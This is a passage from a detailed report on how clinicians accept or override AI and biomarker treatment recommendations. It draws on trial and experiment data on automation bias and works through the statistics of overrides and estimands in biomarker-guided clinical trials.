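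Depression improved substantially in 52.3% of patients in the model's group and 45.1% of controls (odds ratio 1.40, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.87). Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may have come from giving more people intensive therapy rather than from choosing the right people for it. High-intensity treatment went to 56.9% of the model's group and 29.1% of controls. Only 160 patients in the model's group had complex cases, so at least 172 of the 332 who had high-intensity treatment did not. The team had expected complex cases to benefit most, but the gain was statistically significant only among the other patients.

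### Does the form of the advice matter?

The trials with a usable figure differ in what doctors or patients saw and in what the researchers counted.

| Trial | Form of the advice | What the figure counts | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein protocol | Protocol for stopping antibiotics | Departures from the protocol in the biomarker group | 7.8% |
| Delgadillo and colleagues | Recommendation on screen, discussed with the patient | Patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation | 10.3% |
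| Heaney and colleagues | Recommendation passed on by a coordinator | All recommendations | 15% |
| Heaney and colleagues | The same | Recommendations to change the dose | 35% |
| PRORATA | Algorithm for starting and stopping antibiotics | Decisions when patients entered the trial | 21% |
| ProACT | Blood result and prescribing guideline | Departures from the guideline | 35.2% |

This table is a poor basis for ranking forms of advice. Doctors in ProACT often departed from the guideline even though they saw both it and the reading, but they were deciding about possible infections in newly arrived patients, which is quite unlike choosing a course of therapy over the telephone. Differences between countries and specialties could also explain much of the range.

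Comparisons within a single trial are more reliable. In the asthma trial, the same patients rejected about 5% of the advice to keep their dose and 35% of the advice to change it. In the depression trial, clinicians with the same qualifications made choices that differed from the model's for 37% of patients when they couldn't see its recommendation and 10% when they could. The content of the advice and whether people see it before choosing both seem to matter a great deal. No trial here randomised doctors to different forms of the same advice, so the effect of showing or hiding the readings is unknown.

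For a model choosing between SoC1 and SoC2, the asthma result suggests that adherence will be lowest when a patient is already taking one treatment and the model recommends the other. Patients starting treatment may have no current treatment to continue, and these trials don't show how often doctors would object in that case.

### PETRUSHKA: when the output is a ranked list

PETRUSHKA, published in March 2026, comes closest to a model that chooses among established drugs. Its tool uses statistical and machine-learning models built on data from drug trials and health records. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* describes how the tool also collects patients' and clinicians' preferences, particularly about common side effects. It then ranks antidepressants for the doctor and patient to discuss before they make the final choice.

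*AI tool cuts antidepressant drop-out rates by 40%, trial finds* (Pye, 2026) reports that patients whose doctors used the tool were 40% less likely to stop taking their antidepressant within eight weeks than patients in usual care. After 24 weeks they also had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. In *A Decision Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment*, Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) report an average anxiety score of 4.6 with the tool and 5.8 without it, on a scale from 0 to 21. They caution that the trial was not double-blind and was missing a large amount of data.

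Patients who have just discussed side effects and helped to choose a drug may be more willing to keep taking it, whichever drug it is, so the benefit may not come from the model's predictions. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told ConsultantLive that separating the two explanations would take a much larger trial with a different design. His team is planning a double-blind study to find out whether asking patients about their preferences produces the benefit.

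A ranked list also makes overrides harder to define. If the doctor and patient choose the second drug on the list, they have departed from the tool's first choice but not from its advice. The tool also accounts for side effects the patient wants to avoid when it ranks the drugs, so some disagreements never become overrides. The main results cover symptoms and whether patients stayed on the drug, but not how often patients were prescribed the top-ranked drug.

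## Can clinicians tell when the model is wrong?

An override helps a patient only if the model's choice was wrong for that patient. Trials of biomarker advice can rarely show whether the choice was wrong, so most experiments use cases where experts have already agreed on the best answer. Researchers show clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and record how they respond to each.

Clinicians can err by accepting bad advice from the model or by rejecting good advice. Accepting bad advice because they haven't checked it enough is called automation bias. An experiment has to measure both errors, because a doctor can avoid one of them entirely by always overriding the model or always following it. In the experiments so far, doctors stopped most of the obviously dangerous recommendations, but they accepted many subtler errors and rejected a good deal of sound advice.

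### Physicians given wrong answers

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial to measure how far physicians defer to ChatGPT. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), reports the results for 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

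Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set that included errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Looking at the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. In a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be raised scores by 7.6 points.

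The 14-point gap probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice. The comparison group also had ChatGPT recommendations, all of them correct, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. Separating the two effects would have required a group working without AI. But the score averages all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large.

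In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

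So these physicians failed about a third of the time in each direction. Their average still improved a lot, because the model could correct them in far more cases than it could mislead them. Some of the improvement may also have come from reconsidering their answers, since no group did so without the model.

### Stopping an unsafe dose

Those two experiments tested answers to medical questions, mostly about diagnosis. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested treatment decisions in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient. Each of 38 intensive care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For each patient, the doctor then saw recommended doses that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written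 all six recommendations, four of them safe and two dangerously high or low. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion instead. A researcher playing the bedside nurse tried to talk each of the 38 doctors out of one decision, and persuaded only two, both junior, to let an unsafe dose through.

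Catching 83% of dangerous doses is a good result, but the 29% of safe doses that the doctors also stopped matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a model makes the wrong choice for 10 patients in every 100, and investigators respond as these doctors did. They would stop about eight of the 10 wrong choices and about 26 of the 90 right ones. Roughly three-quarters of their 34 overrides would replace a good choice with a worse one. In the experiment, most of the stops were correct because a third of the recommendations were unsafe. With a more accurate model, a larger share of overrides will be mistakes, even if the doctors are just as good at spotting errors.

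This calculation somewhat understates the doctors' performance. They chose widely different doses for the same patient before seeing any advice, so a doctor who stopped a safe dose may have preferred another that was equally safe.

### Advice from a real, imperfect model

Researchers can control the errors they plant in a model's advice, but these may not resemble the mistakes a model actually makes. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a model's genuine recommendations in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their model finds 100 similar moments in past patients' records, groups them by the treatment given, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. On the records of 6,928 patients, its choices appeared better overall than those of the original doctors, but not in some kinds of complex case, such as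 patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

Sivaraman and colleagues gave six complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Five experts had already rated each of the 14 to 16 treatments available for each patient, and a physician's choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating. Each physician decided one case unaided and saw one of three types of advice on the others.

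| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077).

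They didn't achieve this by spotting and ignoring bad advice. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, against 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But when the advice was poor, many chose a plan one step away from it, for example with the recommended amount of fluid but a different decision about vasopressors. These plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023) had observed similar behaviour in 24 intensive care clinicians, who often followed part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying the rest. They called this "negotiation".

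The best plan was often close to the model's, but with only six cases, this may be partly luck. There is also much less room for compromise when a model selects standard treatment in a trial. An investigator who half agrees with SoC1 might delay it or lower the dose, if the protocol allows, but she still has to give SoC1 or SoC2. The most encouraging result in this research therefore depends on a kind of compromise that she may not be able to make.

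### Good advice that clinicians did not use

An earlier experiment more closely resembled a choice between established drugs. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to poor ones. The researchers included one incorrect recommendation for every two correct ones.

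The clinicians averaged 0.357 without recommendations, 0.384 with correct ones and 0.299 with incorrect ones. Only the drop with incorrect recommendations was statistically significant. Their overall average with recommendations was 0.356, almost the same as without them. Someone who followed every top recommendation, right or wrong, would have averaged 0.667. Rejecting correct recommendations lowered the clinicians' average far more than accepting incorrect ones did.

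One reason may be that the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any of them. Investigators in a trial work with one model, but they could not learn much about it until they saw how its choices turned out.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The sepsis and antidepressant experiments fit this pattern. In the sepsis experiment, unaided doctors were better than the model and seemed to gain from its advice. In the antidepressant experiment, the simulated model was better, but the clinicians lost most of its advantage. This is a problem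 for human oversight in trials, because a sponsor will usually want a model to choose treatment only if it expects the model to choose better than doctors do.

However, clinicians sometimes defer to a model when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced were 82.3% and 45.5%.

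Experience helped these radiologists a good deal, but in the sepsis simulation senior doctors stopped only slightly more unsafe doses than junior ones, and the difference was not significant. The junior doctors asked for a second opinion far more often, which may have partly made up for their inexperience.

### Why explanations often fail to help

Showing clinicians why a model made its choice may not help them catch its errors. Jacobs and colleagues listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. When the recommendation was incorrect, clinicians given this explanation had the lowest average score in the experiment, 0.262. That was significantly worse than with no advice, though not clearly worse than with the same wrong advice and no explanation.

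Later studies have also found little benefit from explanations. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed treatment for written sepsis cases. A recommendation alone shifted their fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and one with a list of the most influential variables shifted it by 85 ml. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the recommendations. The cases had no agreed right answers, so the experiment measured influence rather than accuracy. The same group added safe and unsafe labels in its later simulation.

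*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding an explanation raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that when Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from systematically biased models, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

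Most of these explanations describe how the model got from its inputs to its output. For the woman with the weak heart, an explanation might list the ten genes that contributed most to her 72% for SoC1. Her doctor could usefully see that heart function isn't on the list, but couldn't tell whether those genes deserve the weight the model gives them. That depends on how earlier patients with similar tumours fared on each regimen, and the list would look just as reasonable if the model were wrong. At Duke, the biological story about DNA-repair genes was plausible even though the predictions were wrong.

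A plausible explanation can also make an error harder to catch. In the dermatology experiment, physicians judged whether the cited passages supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a passage supported it. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how convincing the passages were, so the physicians who found them convincing may have been less sure to begin with.

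Doctors may not consult an explanation when they most need it. Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 of the doctors in their study. When the AI's advice was unsafe, the doctors looked at its screen more often, but they didn't look more often at the explanations on it, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised dangerous doses from what they already knew.

### Errors that a bedside reader cannot see

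Clinicians can recognize an error in this way when it conflicts with something they know or can look up. In one of the antidepressant cases, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, a condition that makes the drug less suitable under the guidelines. The description mentioned the heart disease, so any clinician could have caught the error. An investigator in a trial has no such information when the error comes from the laboratory or the model.

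| Error | Can the investigator notice it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a contraindication to the selected drug | Yes | The patient's record |
| A biomarker value is absent | Only if the screen shows the gap | A list of the values received |
| The assay reports values on the wrong scale | No | Control samples with known values |
| The model gives a gene the wrong weight | No | Recalculation, or validation against patients' outcomes |

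A simplified model shows why the last two are invisible. Suppose it calculates a patient's log-odds of responding to SoC1 as −1 + 0.5x, where x is her reading for one gene. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% chance, and log-odds of 1 to about 73%. If her true reading is 2, her chance of responding to SoC1 is 50%. Her chance on SoC2, which depends on other genes, is 60%, so the model should select SoC2.

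If the laboratory's equipment is mis-scaled and reports 4 instead of 2, the log-odds for SoC1 rise to 1 and the estimate to 73%, so the model now selects SoC1. If the reading is correct but someone has entered the gene's weight as 1 instead of 0.5, the estimate is again 73%. Either way, the investigator sees 73% for SoC1 and 60% for SoC2. Both figures look ordinary, and she could examine the patient thoroughly without finding a reason to doubt them.

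None of the experiments above tested errors like these. Their errors had to be recognisable, because the researchers needed an agreed answer to score the clinicians against. The errors in the sepsis simulation were also extreme. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) reports that other doctors who tried the simulation's cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. With a model based on predictive biomarkers, experts can't work out the right answer from the patient's record, and there would be little need for the model if they could. The 83% detection rate therefore probably far overstates how often clinicians would catch a wrong choice between two standard regimens, unless something in the patient's record rules one of them out.

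Doctors might instead notice the error from their patients' outcomes, but an experiment described by Digital Health Insights suggests that they can miss even a strong pattern. In the experiment, doctors saw patients whom an AI system had classified for treatment. In one version, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice. Viñas, one of the researchers, attributes the mistake partly to "causal illusion", the belief that two unconnected events are cause and effect. An investigator comparing SoC1 with SoC2 has a harder task, since both treatments work for some patients.

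### From written cases to a real trial

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised studies of medical support from language models have used written cases. Trial investigators differ from volunteers reading such cases in ways that could make them better or worse at catching errors.

An investigator has the advantages of knowing the patient, being able to examine them again, and having to live with the result. The physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, whereas an investigator can often wait until the next day to decide on chemotherapy, or ask a colleague. She may also know things that no written case would include, such as how the patient coped with an earlier treatment.

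Errors will probably be less frequent in a trial than in an experiment. In most of the experiments with planted errors, about a third to a half of the recommendations were wrong. An investigator who has seen 30 reasonable choices in a row has less reason to check the next one carefully. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, she also knows that the sponsor and the ethics committee have approved the model, and she may have to justify any departure from it in writing.

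In the dermatology and simulated-ward experiments, physicians recorded their own decision before they saw any advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The two experiments may therefore understate automation bias in trials where the software sends the model's choice before the investigator has thought about the case.

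*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested whether software could distinguish doctors' notes from real consultations assisted by a chatbot from notes written without one. The software did little better than chance, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This is weak evidence about treatment selection, because doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result as doctors who checked it carefully.

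### Does skill decline with use?

Doctors who rarely make a decision unaided may become worse at making it, and then at reviewing a model that makes it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

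This suggests that regular use of AI made the doctors less attentive or less skilled when they worked without it. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could account for some of the decline. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a visual skill that depends on constant practice, whereas knowledge of which drugs harm a weak heart may fade more slowly.

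A single trial probably won't weaken an investigator's judgement much, because she still chooses between SoC1 and SoC2 for all her patients outside the trial. The risk is greater if hospitals later adopt the model for everyone. Some of the doctors reviewing its choices will then have trained with the model from the start and will seldom have chosen between the two treatments themselves.

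## When do overrides help patients, and what do they do to the trial's result?

In the experiments, clinicians overrode some of a model's wrong choices and some of its right ones. Whether patients gain overall depends on how often each happens and how much each override helps or harms the patient. Some algebra makes this trade-off exact and shows how much a trial's result depends on its investigators.

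### Weighing good overrides against bad ones

Most patients in a biomarker-strategy trial would get the same treatment in either arm, so any difference between following the model and leaving the choice to the investigator comes from the discordant cases, whose share is again d.

Suppose the model is right in a share p of the discordant cases, meaning that its choice gives the patient the better chance of a good outcome. Following it then raises that chance by g. In the other discordant cases, following it lowers the chance by l. Investigators override a share c of the wrong recommendations and a share f of the right ones. After an override, the patient gets what the investigator would have chosen anyway, so she adds nothing to the difference between the arms. That leaves the recommendations that investigators follow:

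effect = d × [p(1 − f)g − (1 − p)(1 − c)l]

Without overrides, c and f are both zero. Subtracting that case leaves the part of the effect that overrides add or take away:

change due to overrides = d × [(1 − p)cl − pfg]

This is positive only if c/f is greater than pg/((1 − p)l). The better the model's record in discordant cases, the better investigators must be at telling its wrong recommendations from its right ones.

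The table uses invented values: d = 0.30, p = 0.7, g = 0.20 and l = 0.15.

| Investigators | c | f | Effect of the model-guided arm | Patients with an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 2.85 percentage points | 0% |
| Mostly override wrong choices | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.24 points | 7.5% |
| Override right choices more often | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.86 points | 8.1% |
| Override at random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.28 points | 6.0% |

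The break-even ratio is about 3.1, so these investigators help patients only if they are more than three times as likely to override a wrong choice as a right one. The override rate is almost the same in the second and third rows, but overrides help patients in one and remove a third of the model's benefit in the other.

The ratio investigators need rises steeply as the model improves, from 1.3 if the model is right in half of the discordant cases to 12 if it is right in 90% of them.

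In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, c was 0.65 and f was 0.36, so the physicians' ratio was 1.8. The break-even ratio, counting all errors equally, was 3.6. In the 219 cases where either the physician or the model, but not both, had been right, the physicians finished with 141 right answers. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given them 171.

This result can reverse when treatment errors do more harm. If a wrong choice lowered patients' chance of a good outcome by 60 percentage points instead of 15, the break-even ratio in the invented trial would fall to about 0.8. Overrides would then help even if investigators rejected right choices slightly more often than wrong ones. The model's accuracy also varies between groups of patients. Among those with a known contraindication, it might be right in only 10% of disagreements, and almost any override would help.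 This is a good reason to allow overrides on stated grounds, because such a rule permits them where the model is most likely to be wrong and the harm is greatest.

The formula uses one average for g and one for l. It may somewhat undervalue investigators' overrides, because investigators probably notice the most harmful errors most easily, as the doctors in the sepsis simulation did.

### Patients who get the same treatment either way

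Overriding 20% of the model's recommendations at random cuts the effect by a fifth. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect, so the trial needs about 56% more patients (1/0.8² ≈ 1.56). If 60% of patients do well without the model, a trial needs about 9,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.85-point effect, or about 14,300 with random overrides.

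Even 9,200 patients is a lot, mainly because 70% of them would get the same treatment in both arms. These patients add chance variation to the result but no information about the model. *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* gives a real example, a lung cancer trial of a gene called ERCC1, which may indicate resistance to cisplatin. Everyone in the control arm received cisplatin and docetaxel. In the other arm, patients whom the test classed as resistant received gemcitabine and docetaxel, and the rest received the same drugs as the control arm. The review generally advises against this design for a single biomarker.

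One solution is to randomise only the discordant patients, a variant in *Study designs for clinical trials applied to personalised medicine*. With the invented values, following the model raises these patients' success rate from 60% to 69.5%. A trial could detect this with about 790 randomised patients, after testing about 2,600 to find them. But investigators would have to commit to a treatment for every patient before learning the model's choice.

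*Randomized Clinical Trials With Biomarkers* (Freidlin, McShane and Korn, 2010) recommends a biomarker-stratified design in most settings. This design, which PROFILE used, randomises patients within each biomarker group, so every patient helps to show whether the treatments' effects differ with the biomarker. Laboratories can measure the biomarker after randomisation. *Phase III Precision Medicine Clinical Trial Designs* (Polley, Korn and Freidlin, 2019) says the evaluation is still unbiased if they don't know the patient's assigned treatment or outcome. But nobody acts on the model's output in this design, so the trial doesn't show how investigators would use it.

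A biomarker-strategy trial can also give a misleadingly good result. PROFILE's planning figures illustrate this, with half the patients in each biomarker group. Giving top-down treatment to IBDhi patients and step-up to IBDlo patients would have put 75% in remission. Whether that looks impressive depends on the control group:

| Control group's treatment | Remission in the control group | Apparent effect of using the biomarker |
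|---|---|---|
| Step-up for everyone | 55% | +20 points |
| Half step-up, half top-down, at random | 67.5% | +7.5 points |
| Top-down for everyone | 80% | −5 points |

If the whole control group had received step-up, choosing each patient's treatment by coin toss would also have seemed to work, with 67.5% in remission against 55%. A coin toss uses no information about the patients, but it gives half of them the better treatment. Kunz, Jaki and Stallard (2018), in *An alternative method to analyse the biomarker‐strategy design*, credit Freidlin and colleagues with noticing this problem and show that it disappears if control patients are randomised between the treatments and the same proportion of patients get each treatment in both arms. Sponsors often don't know that proportion in advance, so Kunz and colleagues also propose an analysis that separates the treatment's overall effect from the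 interaction between treatment and biomarker.

Even when doctors' choices are the control, a model with no predictive value can beat them if they habitually underuse the better treatment and the model simply selects it more often. This could explain the depression trial's result.

### The model alone or the model as investigators use it

In the invented trial, the model's effect is 2.85 points when everyone follows it and 3.24 points when investigators mostly override its mistakes. Both figures are correct, so a sponsor has to decide before the trial which effect it wants to estimate.

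Regulators have a framework for this decision in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from ICH, an international council that harmonises the requirements for medicines. An estimand is a precise description of the treatment effect a trial aims to measure. It has to account for intercurrent events, such as stopping a drug or switching to another, which affect what a patient's outcome means or whether it exists.

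It seems reasonable to treat an override as an intercurrent event, although it doesn't quite fit ICH's definition. The definition covers events "occurring after treatment initiation", and an override usually comes before the first dose. But a biomarker-strategy trial compares ways of choosing treatment, and the model's part begins when its output reaches the investigator, before any override. ICH offers five strategies for handling intercurrent events.

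| Strategy | What it would estimate here | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The effect of the model as investigators used it | The result depends on these investigators' habits |
| Hypothetical | The effect if investigators had not overridden the model | Nobody observed those outcomes |
| Composite | An effect that counts each override as a failure | A patient who recovers on SoC2 has not failed |
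| While on treatment | The effect up to the time of the override | There is usually no treatment before the override |
| Principal stratum | The effect in patients whose investigators would not override the model | Nobody knows which control patients these are |

The treatment policy strategy corresponds to an intention-to-treat analysis. It is the natural choice for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model, if its doctors would use the model much as the trial's investigators did. The same model could produce 3.24 points in one trial and 1.86 in another, so readers need to know how often investigators overrode it and why. ICH asks sponsors to report the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each arm.

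*Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a document for the guideline's working group, reports a view that the treatment policy strategy can cover events not listed in the estimand. A sponsor might cite this view as a reason not to mention overrides. The analysis would still be valid, but another hospital could not tell whether the result would apply to its own doctors.

The hypothetical strategy estimates the model's effect as if no one had overridden it, and how useful that is depends on the reason for the override. ICH doubts that regulators need to know how patients who stopped a drug because of an adverse reaction would have fared if they had continued. An estimate of how the woman with the weak heart would have done on an anthracycline seems similarly unhelpful. It is more useful to know what would have happened if investigators had not overridden the model on a hunch, because a hospital could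 forbid such overrides.

ICH allows a trial to use different strategies for different events if it accurately records the reasons for them. A sponsor could therefore apply the treatment policy strategy to safety overrides and the hypothetical strategy to the rest. This would estimate the model's effect under a rule that allows only safety overrides, but it would still require strong assumptions about unobserved outcomes.

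A trial that forbids overrides would measure the effect of the model alone without those assumptions. But ICH warns that preventing events that would normally happen in practice can make a trial's results less applicable outside the trial, and the ethical objections to binding assignments still apply.

### When similar results are the goal

Some trials aim to show that a new approach is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin, which was three percentage points in OPTIMA. Overrides pose a different danger in these trials because they make the treatments in the two arms more alike, which can hide a real difference between the approaches. For this reason, ICH cautions that an intention-to-treat analysis of such a trial is generally not conservative.

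Suppose a poor model is right in only 10% of discordant cases, with the other invented values unchanged. Following it every time would lower the success rate by 3.45 points, which is outside a three-point margin. If investigators overrode half of its choices at random, the loss would shrink to about 1.7 points, and researchers might well conclude that the model was acceptable. That conclusion would hold for the model as used by those investigators, but at a hospital where doctors accept every recommendation, the success rate would fall by the full 3.45 points.

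### Leaving out the overridden patients

A sponsor might try to estimate the effect of the model alone with a per-protocol analysis, which leaves out patients whose investigators overrode the model. This usually makes the estimate worse, because investigators don't choose those patients at random.

Suppose a model has no effect on patients' outcomes. Each arm of the trial has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are frail. Frail patients have a 30% chance of a good outcome and the others have a 70% chance, so 66% do well in each arm. Investigators in the model's arm override it for all 100 frail patients. The per-protocol analysis excludes those 100, and 70% of the remaining patients do well. The control arm keeps its frail patients, so its rate stays at 66%. The model therefore appears to help by four percentage points, more than the real benefit of the good model in the earlier example.

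ICH says that a per-protocol analysis can be severely biased and may not correspond to any relevant estimand. In the severe asthma trial, the per-protocol analysis made the biomarker algorithm look far more effective than the intention-to-treat analysis did.

Statisticians can try to correct the bias by adjusting for frailty and other recorded differences. But investigators often override a model because of something missing from its data, which may also be missing from the trial's database. If the protocol requires a written reason for each override, the analyst at least has something to adjust for. The trial also has to keep following patients after an override, because their outcomes are needed both for an intention-to-treat analysis and for any comparison of how overridden patients fared.

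### When the model sets only the background treatment

When a model chooses the background treatment in a trial of a new drug, investigators can override it before randomisation without biasing the comparison between arms, because patients are then assigned at random. Overrides after randomisation can bias the comparison if investigators know, or can guess, who is getting the new drug.

Suppose the new drug does nothing, and that 60% of patients do well on SoC1 and 50% on SoC2. The model has selected SoC2 for a large group of patients. Investigators feel that control patients are missing out, so they switch 20% of all control patients from SoC2 to SoC1, but only 5% of patients in the new drug's arm. The control arm's success rate rises by 1.5 percentage points more than the drug arm's (15% of patients times 10 points), so the useless drug appears slightly harmful. A drug with a real benefit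 of three points would seem to have half that benefit.

The bias can also favour the drug. Investigators might worry about combining the new drug with SoC1 and switch more patients in the drug arm to SoC2. If SoC2 were better for those patients, the drug would look more effective than it is.

Equal override rates in the two arms don't guarantee a fair comparison either. Investigators might switch frail patients in one arm and fitter ones in the other, with different effects on the outcome. The sponsor therefore needs to know the direction of each override and the reason for it, as well as the totals. Investigators can protect the comparison more reliably by choosing the background treatment before randomisation, but they must still be able to change it later if the patient's condition requires it.

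Overrides can change the result even when they are balanced between arms. Suppose the new drug raises the success rate by 10 percentage points when added to SoC1 but by only 2 when added to SoC2. If the model puts 70% of patients on SoC1, the drug's average effect is 7.6 points. If overrides reduce that share to 50%, the average is 6 points. Both figures are unbiased, but they apply to different mixes of background treatments. ICH counts a change of background therapy as an intercurrent event unless the treatment definition already includes it, so the estimand should specify who chooses between SoC1 and SoC2 and whether that choice can change.

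### Showing the recommendation at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for comparing the decisions of a person alone, an AI alone and a person with AI. The model produces a recommendation for every case, but the researchers randomise whether the decision-maker sees it. A person always makes the final decision, so the trial doesn't need to make the model's recommendations binding.

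The method is easiest to follow for a choice between chemotherapy and no chemotherapy. A doctor can make two kinds of error. She can give chemotherapy to a patient who would have stayed well without it, or withhold it from one whose cancer then returns. The difficulty is that after chemotherapy nobody can tell whether the patient needed it. These invented results show how randomisation helps:

| Result | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
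|---|---|---|
| No chemotherapy, no relapse | 50% | 56% |
| No chemotherapy, relapse | 6% | 5% |
| Chemotherapy | 44% | 39% |

Because patients were randomised, the share who would stay well without chemotherapy is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Unnecessary chemotherapy fell from 30% of patients to 24% if that share is 80%, or from 20% to 14% if it is 70%. The fall is six points either way, so the researchers don't need to know the share. Missed relapses fell by one point, so total errors fell by seven points. If an unnecessary course of chemotherapy counts as half as bad as a missed relapse, the weighted improvement is four points.

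The method can't measure the model alone as precisely. When the model advises against chemotherapy and the doctor gives it anyway, nobody sees what would have happened without it. If this happens to 8% of patients, their unknown outcomes could make the model anywhere from eight percentage points better than the doctor to eight points worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds, which are closer together when people mostly agree with the model.

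Their own trial tested an algorithm that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released on bail. The algorithm uses the person's age and criminal history, and judges saw its recommendation in a random half of cases. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, judges' decisions differed from the recommendation 30.1% of the time when they could not see it and 24.5% when they could. By the earlier formula for override rates, judges kept to their own view in about 81% of disagreements, compared with about 28% for the clinicians and patients in the depression trial.

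Seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly change how often judges made errors, and it did not clearly help them override the algorithm correctly. The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim data as an illustration of the method, and the behaviour of judges is weak evidence about doctors.

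The method relies on several assumptions, and some are harder to satisfy in a hospital:

- Whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation must be random, or depend only on recorded facts, and every type of case must have some chance of falling in either group.
- Showing the recommendation may affect the outcome only through the decision. A patient who learns that a model picked her drug might take it more faithfully, which would break this assumption.
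- A recommendation in one case must not influence decisions in others. An investigator who has seen 50 recommendations may start to apply the model's pattern to patients whose recommendations she can't see.

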